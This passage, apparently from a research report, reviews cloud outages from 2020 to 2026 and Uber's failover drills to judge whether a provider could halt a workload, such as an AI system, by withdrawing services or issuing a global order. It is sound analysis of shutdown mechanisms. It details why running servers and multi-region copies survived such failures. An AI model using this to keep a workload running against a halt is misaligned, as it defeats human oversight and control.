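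- Some requests to STS for temporary credentials, until 1:19 AM and again from 8:31 AM to 9:59 AM.
- Queries in Redshift, a service for analyzing large amounts of data, until 2:21 AM. Some Redshift clusters (groups of servers that hold the data and run the queries) stayed down much longer.

Changes that froze there:

- Launches of EC2 servers, which failed or were unreliable until 1:50 PM.
- Changes to existing servers on machines without a lease, until 5:28 AM at the latest.
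- Launches of containers, with full recovery at 2:20 PM.
- Creating and updating Lambda functions, until 2:24 AM.
- Creating and modifying Redshift clusters, until 2:21 AM.

Things that ran on:

- EC2 servers that customers had launched before the outage.
- Copies of DynamoDB tables in other regions.

If a program had to open new connections to DynamoDB, it could not do its job, even though its server kept running and stayed healthy by AWS's measure. That might be enough to halt an AI system that could do nothing without its database, but it would not be enough if the worry were about the computation itself.

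### The Redshift clusters that lost their credentials

The Redshift clusters that stayed down are the closest thing in either outage to a successful halt by withdrawal. The servers in a cluster use temporary credentials, and on October 20 some of these expired without being renewed. Redshift's automation then tried to replace the servers, as designed, but EC2 could not launch the replacements. The affected clusters got stuck partway through the process and could not answer queries.

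These clusters did not recover by themselves when DynamoDB returned. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 AM, and replacement servers began to launch at 2:46 PM. Operators restored the last clusters at 4:05 AM on October 21, almost 26 hours after DynamoDB came back.

Taking away credentials can therefore stop a running service for a long time. But the stoppage depended on how AWS had built Redshift. If the automation had left the old servers alone and kept trying to renew their credentials, the clusters might have resumed in the early morning. The loss also affected only some clusters, and AWS could not have chosen which ones. AWS also could not have reversed it quickly, and quick reversal is another condition for a useful halt point. A provider that deliberately withdrew a service like DynamoDB could expect a similarly slow and untidy recovery.

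### Effects outside Northern Virginia in 2025

AWS reports a few effects of the 2025 outage beyond the region. None of them involved a server stopping.

One was sign-in to the web console. From 11:51 PM to 1:25 AM, people who signed in as the root user, an AWS account's original login with full control, got errors when they tried to reach the console in other regions. Employees who signed in through their employer's login system, known as federated sign-in, also got errors if the employer had set it up through AWS's general sign-in address. AWS also reports failures for ordinary IAM users, but doesn't list them among the problems in other regions.

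For about an hour and a half, some of the people best placed to stop a workload in Ireland or Tokyo had trouble signing in to the console. This did not affect the workload, since programs don't use the console, and AWS reports no failure of programs' credentials in other regions.

From 11:47 PM to 1:20 AM, Redshift customers in every region could not run queries using IAM user credentials. To handle such a query, Redshift looked up the user's groups, and a defect made it send that lookup to IAM in Northern Virginia, where the identity control plane is. When IAM had trouble there, the queries failed. Customers outside Northern Virginia who used "local" logins, which belong to Redshift itself, were unaffected.

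This is the clearest case in the two reports of a fault in Virginia stopping everyday work on other continents. The dependency was also hidden in the fullest sense, because AWS calls it a defect and customers could not reasonably have expected it. It would have been of little use for halting a workload, since the fault blocked only queries to one service from one kind of login, and AWS could remove the dependency by fixing the defect.

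The third effect was on customer support. In 2021 AWS's support system relied on the internal network, and customers had trouble opening cases for almost seven hours. AWS then promised a new design that would run in several regions. In 2025 the Support Center moved to another region as intended, but customers still could not open, view or update cases from 11:48 PM to 2:40 AM.

The cause was bad account metadata. AWS had designed the Support Center to fail open, skipping the metadata check if it got no successful response. That night the metadata system did respond, but with invalid responses, so the Support Center blocked legitimate customers. They probably would have got in if the metadata system had not responded at all.

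Google's quota system works the same way by design. An operator who could mark an account as blocked in the metadata might therefore shut it out of a service in every region where the service ran. The 2025 outage suggests that such a block could take effect even after a service had moved to another region. But it shows only that people lost access to support, which no running workload depends on.

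### Effects outside Northern Virginia in 2021

The 2021 outage also affected other regions, though AWS's summary gives less detail. Because the commercial regions share one Route 53 control plane, a company that ran everything in Singapore could not edit its DNS records for seven hours. Congestion also kept the tool that updates AWS's status page from switching properly to a standby region, but AWS had updates working by 8:22 AM.

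Root logins also failed in all regions that day. AWS said so at 11:26 AM, according to Gurobi's copy of the live updates, and added that customers could still sign in to consoles outside Northern Virginia with an IAM role. An hour later, AWS recommended IAM users or roles to anyone who could not use the root login. But the summary AWS published three days later mentions sign-in failures only in the affected region.

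The omission was notable, and the same weakness showed up again in 2025. The omission also means readers can't treat AWS's summaries as complete lists of effects outside Northern Virginia. Either outage may have had others that AWS never reported or never noticed.

### Did multi-region systems break?

AWS's reports on the December 2021 and October 2025 outages provide only limited evidence that running in several regions did not help.

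Neither report describes a server, container or database stopping outside Northern Virginia. The most direct evidence comes from DynamoDB's global tables, which keep copies of a table in several regions. During the 2025 outage, customers could still read and write the copies in other regions. Changes moving to or from Northern Virginia arrived late, and the copies did not fully catch up until 2:32 AM. For those customers, the multi-region design worked, though some data was out of date.

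Recovery plans were more fragile. In 2021, a company that planned to switch regions by editing a DNS record would have had to wait seven hours. In 2025, a company whose emergency plan started with the root login would have lost about an hour and a half. Customers who had prepared as AWS advises, with backup servers already running and automatic redirection in place, would not have needed to edit DNS or log in as root. The exception is Redshift, whose customers could have followed all of that advice and still had queries fail in every region.

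AWS's reports can't be used to tell how many customers had built global dependencies of their own. Suppose a company ran servers in Ireland and Oregon, but each of its programs read its settings from one DynamoDB table in Virginia. When the programs needed a new connection to that table during the outage, they would have failed in both places. From the outside, this would look like the failure of a multi-region system, although the copies in both regions depended on Virginia. AWS's summaries don't count such cases because, from the provider's side, only DynamoDB in Virginia had failed.

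Both outages are fairly strong evidence against withdrawal as a general way to halt a workload. AWS lost a large part of its management systems in its most important region, for almost seven hours in the first outage and over fourteen in the second, but it reported that customers' already running servers were unaffected. If someone had caused either outage to stop a workload with copies in four regions, all four copies would probably have kept running. The outage would also have disrupted many other customers and made that person's own shutdown orders harder to carry out.

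### November 2026

Two more recent incidents fit the same pattern, as far as the available facts show. On November 11, 2026, AWS's Tokyo region had trouble launching servers for several hours, mainly in one availability zone. AWS (2026) reported in its event feed that existing servers were unaffected. But they could lose their connection if someone changed their network settings, because the system that distributes such changes was delayed. AWS advised customers not to make these changes. In a partial freeze like this one, a change may appear to succeed and then have unwanted effects. This is another reason to be wary of relying on a damaged control plane to shut down a workload cleanly.

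Four days later, on November 15, Northern Virginia had connectivity problems. outages.live's *AWS* (2026) puts the start at 12:38 UTC and reproduces two short posts that AWS made within the next seven minutes. AWS said that it was investigating, and that the problems also affected new AWS sign-ups and sign-in requests to IAM Identity Center, which lets a company's employees reach all its AWS accounts with one login. Within twenty minutes, Seyfferth's *AWS meldet Verbindungsprobleme in der Region US-EAST-1* (2026) offered advice to companies with servers in Frankfurt. They had good reason to take an interest, because during an earlier Identity Center fault in Northern Virginia, customers who used the service there could be unable to sign in even to other regions' consoles, according to AWS updates copied by the monitoring company IsDown. It is unclear whether that happened again on November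 15. AWS's two posts mentioned neither a cause nor any effect on running servers, and the company does not appear to have published a fuller account.

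## Incident reports of faults that reached every region at once

AWS's outages of 2021 and 2025 began in one region and affected other regions only where they relied on it. But a cloud can also fail everywhere at once even when no region relies on another. Each region has its own machines and its own copy of the software, but all regions use the same data, such as quotas or the settings for web traffic. The provider copies every change in that data around the world within seconds or minutes, so a change that makes the software crash will crash it in every region.

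Providers have good reasons to copy settings this fast. If a company blocks an attacker in Frankfurt and the block takes an hour to reach Singapore, the attacker can get in through Singapore in the meantime.

These faults resemble accidental halts by instruction, as does the empty DNS record that began AWS's 2025 outage, but unlike that fault they reached every region. They are therefore better evidence than AWS's outages of how fast a deliberate order could reach every region and what it might stop.

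### Google, June 12, 2025

Google uses a system called Service Control to check API requests, including whether they are within quota. Service Control runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a regional database. But Google manages quotas globally, so it copies any change to these databases worldwide almost instantly.

Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) reproduces Google's updates and its preliminary and full reports on the outage. In the full report, Google traces the outage to two changes made two weeks apart.

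On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. It released the code region by region, which normally lets engineers stop if the first regions have trouble. But the check ran only when a certain kind of policy triggered it, and no policy did during the release, so the code reached every region without ever running. The network monitoring company ThousandEyes explains that a mistake in the code would make the program crash if a policy had blank fields, because it would try to use data that didn't exist.

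At about 10:45 AM Pacific time on June 12, an automated update added a policy with blank fields. Within seconds, Google's databases had copied it around the world. In each region, Service Control read the policy, crashed, restarted, read it again and crashed again.

Google was careless with the data, although it had been careful with the code. It also did not put the new check behind a feature flag, a setting that would have let it turn on the check for its own projects first. Google thinks a flag would have exposed the mistake before it reached customers.

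Engineers were investigating within 2 minutes and had found the cause within 10. Google had released the May code with a "red button", a switch that turns off the new check. The button was ready about 25 minutes into the incident, and engineers had applied it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start. Smaller regions recovered first.

The large Iowa region, us-central1, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. So many copies of Service Control restarted there at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Service Control should have waited random, increasing intervals between attempts, but Google had not built this in. Engineers limited the restarts and sent some of the load to other databases.

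The preliminary report gives a longer recovery time for the other regions, about two hours. Google may have timed different things, since a region could have the bypass in place while some of its products still returned errors. Vertex AI's prediction service, which runs AI models for customers, was the last product to recover, at 6:18 PM.

The red button was also an instruction that reached every region, and it worked. Once it was ready, engineers applied it worldwide in about 15 minutes. It turned off a check without stopping customers' workloads, but a provider that had prepared a similar switch to stop one customer's servers could perhaps apply it about as fast.

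### What kept running on June 12

Google's preliminary report has one sentence on whether running servers survived: "Existing streaming and IaaS resources were not impacted." IaaS (infrastructure as a service) includes the virtual machines that customers rent, so by Google's account, existing virtual machines kept running. Google neither repeated nor retracted this statement in the full report, which it published about 17 hours later.

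In the preliminary report, Google also lists Compute Engine, its virtual machine rental service, among the affected products. The two statements can both be true if requests to create or change machines failed while existing machines kept running.

Customers' experiences mostly fit this reading. Converlens (2025) reported that its application servers and databases stayed up and its engineers could reach them. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) describes systems that were still operating but had trouble with online orders and payments. GitLab's *Incident Review* reports that the code-hosting company had problems starting new runners (the machines that test code). Its website-hosting service went down completely because the service stores its pages in Google's file storage.

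Confluent (2025), which runs data-streaming services, reported that some of its data-processing jobs on Google Cloud could not make progress or produce output. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's statement, because a machine can be running while the job on it waits for a file.

The outage therefore went further than the freezes at AWS. Programs that constantly used Google's storage lost access to it in many regions within minutes, which effectively stopped some of them temporarily.

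Despite Google's rule about failing open on quota errors, the crash of Service Control blocked requests around the world, and customers got 503 ("service unavailable") errors. The rule makes an exception for services that cannot reach the checking system at all, which may partly explain what happened. Google has since promised to make Service Control fail open.

Anyone who needed to halt a workload that morning would also have had trouble, because shutting down a virtual machine requires an API request, and many API requests were failing. Google's status page was down for about an hour too, and some customers lost their own monitoring, so an owner whose request succeeded might not have been able to confirm that the machine had stopped.

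A fault in May 2025 affected shutdowns more directly. Google rents out spare capacity cheaply as Spot VMs, virtual machines that it may shut down when it needs the capacity back. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025) records almost nine hours of problems "affecting Spot VM termination globally". Whether the fault caused unintended shutdowns or prevented intended ones, it affected a system that Google uses to end customers' work. A provider's shutdown system, like any other part of a cloud, can fail in many regions at once.

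### Microsoft, October 29, 2025

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives web traffic for other applications. It has edge sites around the world, and a visitor connects to one of them, which passes the request on to the application. Visitors may come from anywhere, so Microsoft sends each customer's settings to every site. According to Microsoft, a site serves hundreds of thousands of customers, and the usual ways of separating them, such as giving each its own hardware, are impractical there. One customer's settings can therefore crash a server that many others are using.

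Unlike Google, Microsoft did send out new settings in stages. The system waited about a minute after each stage and went on only if the servers still looked healthy. Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025) contains a copy of Microsoft's final review, which explains how a fault got past these checks (times are in UTC):

1. At 15:35, a particular sequence of customer changes passed through two different versions of the control plane. The changes were valid, but the control plane turned them into settings that the data plane could not handle.
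2. The settings reached a test stage at 15:36. They caused a crash only after about five minutes, during a background task, so the servers passed every check.
3. By 15:39, most edge sites had the settings. Because the rollout appeared to have succeeded, the system saved them as the "last known good" copy, which it would use to undo a bad change.
4. Crashes began at 15:41 and had spread to all edge sites by 15:45. The protection system detected them and blocked further changes at 15:43, but the bad settings were already almost everywhere.

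The fault took five minutes to appear, so checks a minute apart could not catch it. The system had also saved the bad settings as the good copy, so that copy could not be used to recover.

Engineers decided not to use older copies either, because they worried about stability. They began editing the latest copy by hand at 17:10 to remove the bad settings, and began sending it out at 17:40. All edge sites could get it within ten minutes. But each site then had to reload every customer's settings, and engineers had to bring traffic back gradually so that it didn't overwhelm the first sites to recover. Microsoft says the data plane took about four and a half hours to recover. Customers had normal service again at 00:05, almost eight and a half hours after the crashes began.

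After the stoppage, Microsoft blocked customers from changing their Front Door settings until November 5 while it added safeguards. A provider that used a similar system to halt a workload might then face the same choice between reopening quickly and making sure the problem would not return.

The outage stopped requests. ThousandEyes observed edge servers cutting off connections immediately, whereas an overloaded server would usually have slowed down first. Microsoft's list of affected services, which is only partial, does not include virtual machines. A server behind Front Door would presumably have kept running with few or no visitors. Users of a public chatbot on that server would have experienced something close to a halt, but the outage would probably have made no difference to a model being trained there.

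Administrators had a harder time because the Azure Portal, the website where customers manage their resources, depended on Front Door until Microsoft rerouted it at 17:26. Some of Entra's functions for managing users and access also failed, and customers had trouble opening support cases, even by phone.

### Why the October 9 fault stayed partial

Front Door had also failed twenty days earlier, but less completely. According to Microsoft's preliminary review, which Boltrics copied to its status page, a defect in the control plane had again produced faulty customer settings that crashed the data plane. This time the protection system blocked the settings, but engineers then bypassed it during a manual cleanup, and the settings spread.

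According to Microsoft's timeline, reproduced in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), the cleanup started at 07:30 UTC and the first effects on customers came at 07:50. Monitoring had detected the problem by 08:13, and servers were restarting automatically by 09:08. The effects peaked at 09:15.

The October 9 fault most likely stayed partial because it spread slowly, over almost an hour and a half, so engineers were already responding while much of the network still worked. On October 29, most sites had the bad settings before the first site crashed, and four minutes later the crashes were everywhere.

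A deliberate halt order would involve the same trade-off. If a provider sent the order out in slow stages, someone could catch a mistake, such as the wrong customer's name, before it did much harm, but the workload would keep running in the regions not yet reached. Sending the order everywhere at once would avoid that delay but leave no time to catch a mistake.

Microsoft's Enterprise Configuration Service is an internal store from which many Microsoft services take their settings. BleepingComputer reports that a faulty deployment to it once caused a worldwide Microsoft 365 outage of about five hours. The store can also change settings for a single customer or user, so a system like it could help halt one customer's workload without affecting others, at least for services that read their settings from it.

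### Two identity failures in 2020

On December 14, 2020, people around the world could not sign in to Gmail, YouTube and other Google services for 47 minutes. In its incident report, Google blamed its automated quota system. During a move to a new version, parts of the old one stayed in place and wrongly reported the central identity service's usage as zero. After a grace period, the new version cut the service's quota, and the service could no longer update its data. For security, it refuses requests when its data is out of date. The service accounts that customers' programs use on Google Cloud kept working, so the outage locked out people, including many who might have wanted to shut something down, but left the workloads running. It also showed that a quota can disable a running service, even a critical one, if the service needs fresh resources to keep working.

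Microsoft's identity service, then called Azure AD, had failed for about three hours that September. Tech Monitor quotes Microsoft's explanation that an update meant for a test group crashed the service as it started up. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* reports that Microsoft normally contains such faults by releasing updates to five groups over several days, but a defect made the release system misread its instructions and send the update to all five at once. New software caused the failure, and the shared weakness was Microsoft's own system for releasing software gradually.

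### Facebook, October 2021

On October 4, 2021, Facebook cut itself off from the internet for about six hours. According to the company, engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to measure capacity on the backbone, the network that links its data centers. The command took down the whole backbone, and a tool that should have blocked it had a bug. Facebook's DNS servers then stopped announcing their locations to the rest of the internet, as they were designed to do if they lost contact with the data centers, and engineers had to travel to the buildings to make repairs. Facebook reported that power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and it restored traffic gradually because a sudden rise in power use could have endangered electrical systems. The drop is some of the best evidence in these cases that computation fell, since servers with no requests to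 answer do less work. But the servers stayed on, and a job that needed nothing from outside its building could have continued.

### Cloudflare, November 2025 and February 2026

Cloudflare, which protects websites and speeds them up, runs a network much like Front Door. Its failure on November 18, 2025 began with a change to database permissions, according to its incident report. The change made a query return duplicate entries, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognize automated visitors. Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. The larger file exceeded a size limit in the software that read it, and the software crashed. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Most traffic was normal after about three hours, and everything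 was working after almost six.

The failure on February 20, 2026 made some Cloudflare customers unreachable from the internet while other customers' traffic continued. The affected customers had brought their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces to other networks that traffic for those addresses should come to it. Cloudflare reported that an automated clean-up task was supposed to remove only addresses due for deletion, but a mistake in its request returned all the addresses customers had brought. The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, roughly a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it. Full recovery took about seven hours, though some customers restored their own service sooner through Cloudflare's dashboard. A provider could use the same kind of withdrawal to cut off a chosen customer in every region. The customer's servers would keep running, though,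 and this case suggests that the provider would also have to stop the customer from turning the addresses back on.

### Two Microsoft outages in 2026 with other causes

Faults can also spread widely without any bad settings. On September 30, 2026, Azure's network gateways had trouble in 33 regions. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) explains that the company had paused updates to a group of gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time on a schedule the regions shared, and the restarting gateways all requested their settings. An earlier change had made these requests slower to process, and the control plane in each affected region became overloaded.

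The fault mostly affected attempts to manage network services, which sometimes failed, but some companies lost the private connection between their offices and Azure. Each of these connections has redundant gateways so that one can work while another updates. Microsoft's system marked the first gateway as healthy before that gateway had its settings back, then updated the second, so neither could carry traffic. After about 30 minutes of failed requests, a gateway would load the last good settings from its own disk, and the connection returned. These stored copies were sound, unlike Front Door's bad copy in 2025, and they limited the effect of losing the control plane. If a provider tried to halt such a gateway by withdrawing its control plane, the gateway would presumably recover in the same way.

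On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed around the world. All its traffic passes through gateway servers, and in July Microsoft had installed an update on them that could make a server lock up under heavy load. That day, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateway, and nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service when US demand peaked. As servers locked up, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too, and eventually more than 80% of the servers stopped responding. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) uses traffic data from broadband providers to trace the spread from Santiago and Chicago across most of North America within eight minutes and around the world within about 20. Microsoft divides the network to keep a failure within one region, but the barriers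 did not hold, and its preliminary report did not explain why, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

Recovery was slow partly because waiting phones and computers kept trying to connect and overwhelmed each server as it came back. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one that was months old. Exchange traffic did not begin to recover until almost 18 hours after it collapsed, making this one of the longest outages described here. The outage did not stop Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive, which could switch to other gateways, and Infoblox saw their traffic follow its normal daily pattern.

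### What incident reports can establish

Google's report on the June 12 outage is enough to prove that a cloud with separate software and databases in each region can still fail in every region within minutes. Outsiders could have seen the errors but could not have traced them to the blank fields.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how often faults reach every region. Providers write detailed reports about serious outages, and the worldwide ones attract the most attention. Microsoft's protection system stopped the faulty settings before October 9, and the public might never have heard of them if engineers had not later released them. There may be thousands of similar near misses for every outage, or only a few. So nobody can estimate from these cases how likely a bad setting is to spread worldwide, or how reliably a deliberate order would spread.

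Companies also revise their accounts of outages. InfoQ (2025) quotes Microsoft's early description of the October 29 outage, which blamed an "inadvertent tenant configuration change", a phrase that sounds like a customer's mistake. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* covers the same preliminary review. In the final review, Microsoft called the customers' changes valid and blamed its own software. Microsoft also changed its explanation of the November 2026 outage. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, but Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance.

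Sources can differ on when an outage began, and therefore on how long it lasted. According to Microsoft's final report, summarized in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the effects began at 16:20 UTC and lasted almost 24 hours. Infoblox's data show the collapse starting at about 17:35. Both times could be right if a smaller problem came before the collapse.

The reports mostly cover failed requests and contain little about whether computation continued, which is their most serious gap for assessing a halt. Customers complain when they can't reach a service, so companies explain why they couldn't. Google gave one sentence to whether existing machines kept running, and Facebook mentioned power use only because it made recovery harder. The lack of reports of stopped computation is fairly good evidence that there was no widespread shutdown, since customers would have noticed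 if their servers had shut down on every continent. Smaller effects, such as jobs that stalled while they waited for data, could easily have gone unreported.

### The incidents compared

No company reported that any of these outages shut down customers' running servers everywhere. Several faults spread within minutes, but recovery usually took hours. A provider that used these systems to halt a workload could therefore probably act quickly, but should not count on reversing the halt quickly. The table uses the companies' own times unless it notes otherwise.

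| Outage | What was shared | Time to spread | What stopped | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, December 2020 | Central identity service and its quota | Unclear; a grace period delayed the effect | Sign-ins by people; programs' service accounts kept working | 47 minutes |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Backbone network | Minutes | Requests from outside; power use fell, so computation probably did too | About 6 hours |
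| Google, June 2025 | Quota policies | Seconds for the data | Many API requests; existing virtual machines kept running | 40 minutes to apply the bypass; up to 2 hours 40 minutes in Iowa; longer for some products |
| Microsoft, October 9, 2025 | Front Door settings | About 85 minutes from first effects to peak | Some web requests | About 8 hours |
| Microsoft, October 29, 2025 | Front Door settings | 4 minutes to most sites; crashes at all sites within 10 | Web requests; no reported effect on running servers | Almost 8.5 hours |
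| Cloudflare, November 2025 | File for recognizing automated visitors | Minutes | Web requests | About 3 hours for most traffic; almost 6 for everything |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | System for announcing customers' addresses | Under an hour | Traffic to some customers; no reported effect on their servers | About 7 hours |
| Microsoft, September 2026 | Update schedule and a slow control-plane change | In waves over several hours | Some management requests and private connections | Under 6 hours |
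| Microsoft, November 2026 | Gateway software and automatic rerouting | About 20 minutes, by Infoblox's data | Email requests | Almost 18 hours before traffic began to recover, by Infoblox's data; almost 24 hours in all |

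## Outside measurements, drills and the loss of a region

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies whose systems failed, but outsiders can check some of it. Monitoring companies send test requests to cloud services from many places, insurers estimate what outages cost, and some large customers rehearse losing a region. A harsher test than any drill came in March 2026, when drone strikes wrecked parts of two AWS regions.

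### October 20, 2025, seen from outside

ThousandEyes continuously tests whether it can reach thousands of online services and how well they respond. The tests show roughly where a request fails, either on the way to the provider or after it arrives. According to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025), data began to go missing at 6:49 AM UTC (11:49 PM Pacific time) at the edge of AWS's network in Ashburn, Virginia. AWS puts the start of the outage within a minute of that.

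By 7:55 AM UTC this loss had cleared, but connections were timing out, and some servers later replied with 503 errors. Traffic was reaching AWS, but the systems behind the network edge couldn't handle it. These observations support AWS's account of when and where the trouble began, but they can't confirm the cause. ThousandEyes took its explanation of the faulty DNS software from AWS's own report.

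ThousandEyes also revised its findings. In its first update, on the day of the outage, it put the start at about 7:55 and reported no network problems. Four days later, it added the earlier data loss to its account.

Parametrix, which sells insurance against outages, monitors more than 7,000 providers of cloud services and online software. Its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* reports that about 30% of them had some disruption, almost double the share in Google's June 2025 outage, even though Google's fault reached every region and AWS's began in one. The number of bystanders affected may therefore depend more on how many companies use a service than on how many regions the fault reaches.

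Parametrix divides the outage into two phases. For the first 2 hours and 36 minutes, it found EC2, Lambda and API Gateway "largely unavailable". In the second phase, which lasted 7.5 hours, customers mainly had trouble launching new servers. For 3 hours and 15 minutes of that phase, launches often failed in three of the region's six availability zones, with only minor trouble in the other three. Companies that already had enough servers in place were less affected in this phase, as expected with static stability.

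The first phase is harder to reconcile with AWS's statement that existing servers kept running. Both accounts could be right if Parametrix was testing whether it could launch or manage servers. Outside tests can't easily settle this, because a server running a long calculation without responding to requests looks the same from outside as one that is switched off. Academic researchers do not appear to have published their own measurements of this outage.

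### Maps of who depends on whom

Researchers have been mapping the web's dependence on outside providers for years. *Assessing Resilience in Authoritative DNS Infrastructure Supporting Government Services* (2025) cites studies of this from 2020 and 2023. *Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) tests whether such results change with the VPN (a service that routes traffic through another location) that researchers use to collect them. Measurements through different VPNs agreed 96% of the time on which organizations web pages depend on, so the older finding that the web relies heavily on a few infrastructure companies seems solid.

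*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) covers AI systems more directly. It tracks internet-exposed servers running Ollama, software for running AI models on one's own or rented machines. Ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 46.69% of the weighted observations. The top five accounted for 33.51%, so those five companies acting together could reach about a third of the exposed servers. But more than half were outside the top ten, and even a perfect halt mechanism at those ten providers would miss them. The sample also leaves out properly secured servers.

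Neither study can reveal dependencies hidden inside a provider or inside a customer's own programs.

### Harm to bystanders

The October outage is the best available guide to the harm bystanders would suffer if a provider deliberately shut off a service like DynamoDB in a major region.

Estimates of the outage's reach vary because they measure different things. The outage tracker DownDetector received over 11 million user reports about more than 2,500 companies, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Amazon cloud outage takes down many online services around the world*. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated that the outage affected nearly 70,000 organizations, including more than 2,000 large ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts the reach at more than 60 countries, but that paper is about data storage and did not measure the outage.

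The companies Parametrix lists include the payment app Venmo, the ride service Lyft and McDonald's, which lost some ordering systems. CyberCube says companies in the UK and Europe were also affected, although most customers of the Virginia region are American.

In October 2026 a smaller failure occurred in Google's London region when an underground cable fault cut the main power supply to one of its three availability zones. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports about six hours of trouble that affected banks, courts and hospitals, and the customers included HSBC, Lloyds and Royal Mail. A provider that withdrew a service such customers needed in every region could cause similar trouble in many countries at once.

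Parametrix estimates that the October 2025 outage cost US companies $500 million to $650 million. CyberCube's preliminary estimate of what insurers would pay is $38 million to $581 million, and it expected the true figure to be near the low end. The two estimates are compatible because companies' losses can exceed insurance payouts. CyberCube assumed that AWS would compensate customers and that many companies would not claim for such a short outage. Parametrix says most cyber policies cover only losses after a waiting period of 8 to 12 hours.

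Both companies have a commercial interest. Parametrix sells policies that pay out for short outages, so large uninsured losses help it sell them. CyberCube sells to insurers, and in its announcement it praises the industry for staying levelheaded. Neither announcement includes the full calculation.

Dividing Parametrix's total by CyberCube's count gives an average loss of about $7,000 to $9,000 per organization. This estimate is very crude, since Parametrix counts only US losses. The monitoring company New Relic, which Haranas cites, puts the average cost of a high-impact outage much higher, at $1.85 million per hour, so most of the affected organizations probably lost little while a few lost a great deal.

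The timing also kept costs down, because the first phase came at night in the United States. A provider responding to an emergency might not be able to choose the hour.

### What a longer withdrawal might cost

Insurers have ways to estimate losses from outages of other lengths. Lopez and Nkameni (2026), in *Cloud failure and cyber insurance*, divide a customer's interruption into three periods: full disruption, partial disruption once a backup plan starts, and a gradual recovery after the provider's service returns. In slightly simplified notation, the loss is

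L = a × [T − (1 − b) × max(T − U, 0)] + a × r × V / 2

Here *a* is the cost of one day without the service, *T* is the length of the outage, *U* is the time until the backup plan starts, *V* is the customer's recovery time after the outage, and *b* is the fraction of the loss that remains with the backup running. In the last term, *r* equals *b* if the backup started in time and 1 if it did not. Lopez and Nkameni then scale the loss by the company's turnover and by how much of its cloud-dependent business relies on that provider.

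A common rule of thumb, taken from a 2018 Lloyd's report, is that a day's interruption costs 1/365 of annual turnover. Suppose a company with a turnover of $365 million relies entirely on one provider, so each lost day costs $1 million. If the provider is down for 12 hours and the company needs another 12 to recover, it loses $500,000 during the outage and $250,000 during the recovery. A backup plan that starts after six hours and prevents 60% of the losses from then on reduces the total from $750,000 to $450,000.

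Reversing a deliberate withdrawal would therefore not end the harm immediately. Turnover is also a poor measure for a hospital or a court, where a lost day can do serious damage without costing much revenue. For a shop, lost turnover may be larger than the actual loss, since some customers come back the next day.

An outage of several days would be far more expensive. In an older, undated estimate, Verisk put the economic loss at $15 billion (range $11 billion to $19 billion) if a top cloud provider went offline in the United States for three to six days. Insurers would cover up to $3 billion, and businesses outside the thousand largest would bear 63% of the loss. Cloud use has grown a lot, so the total loss would probably be higher now.

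This matters because a halt by withdrawal might have to last for days. AWS regions can renew temporary credentials for at least a day without Virginia, and some workloads could continue for much longer. Less-prepared bystanders could fail well before the workload the provider wanted to stop.

### Drills at Uber

Companies can look for hidden dependencies by deliberately switching off parts of their systems. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) describes about 43 drills on Uber's live systems and more than 70 in a test environment.

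Uber runs about 6,000 small services in two regions, using both its own data centers and rented cloud servers. Each region used to have enough capacity to run the whole business if the other failed, which left half the machines idle. Uber now lets less important services use that spare capacity and shuts them down if a region fails at a busy time. The plan works only if the important services can run without the less important ones.

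In one week of 2025, about half of Uber's 62 trillion internal requests went from a more important service to a less important one. Some of these dependencies failed closed, so a fault in a less important service could stop a more important one.

Uber used two kinds of software to find unsafe dependencies. One monitors live traffic and flags a dependency if a service consistently returns errors when another service fails. The other reads a program's code before release and traces whether an error could pass through it. Together they found 4,155, of which 3,041 came from live traffic and 1,114 from code. Engineers fixed them by changing the code, redesigning a service, or moving the minor service to a class that stays on.

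The drills then test whether the fixes work. Engineers gradually block traffic to the less important services, from 0% to 100%, and watch for errors elsewhere. New versions of important services must also keep working for five minutes with the less important ones blocked. Over 45 days, with about 8,000 releases a week, that test caught three new problems.

Uber had already been through 78 regional failovers from 2020 to 2023, but these would have left many of the unsafe dependencies hidden because every service had a full copy in the surviving region.

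### A deliberate stop in practice

Uber used the new system in a real failover on January 26, 2026. Its software immediately stopped all running copies of less important services, bypassing the normal shutdown procedure to save time, and blocked traffic to those services. It also suspended a safety mechanism that could have interfered with removing so many services at once.

Some services restarted elsewhere within the hour. To make room, Uber also shut down lower-priority jobs in clusters it uses for data analysis and machine-learning training. Non-production services, such as staging copies, stayed off until the next day, when operators moved everything back in about 15 minutes. Availability for core trips in Uber's top 100 cities stayed at 99.97% throughout the 17 hours.

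This was a halt by instruction, and it was fast, selective and easy to reverse. The drills tested stopping some services to keep Uber's main business running, but not stopping a whole workload in both regions. Uber also knew what each service did and had spent two years sorting and preparing the services, advantages that a cloud provider would lack with a customer's workload.

The system covers only services that store no data of their own, which use about 75% of Uber's processor cores. It excludes databases, which are harder to stop and restart safely.

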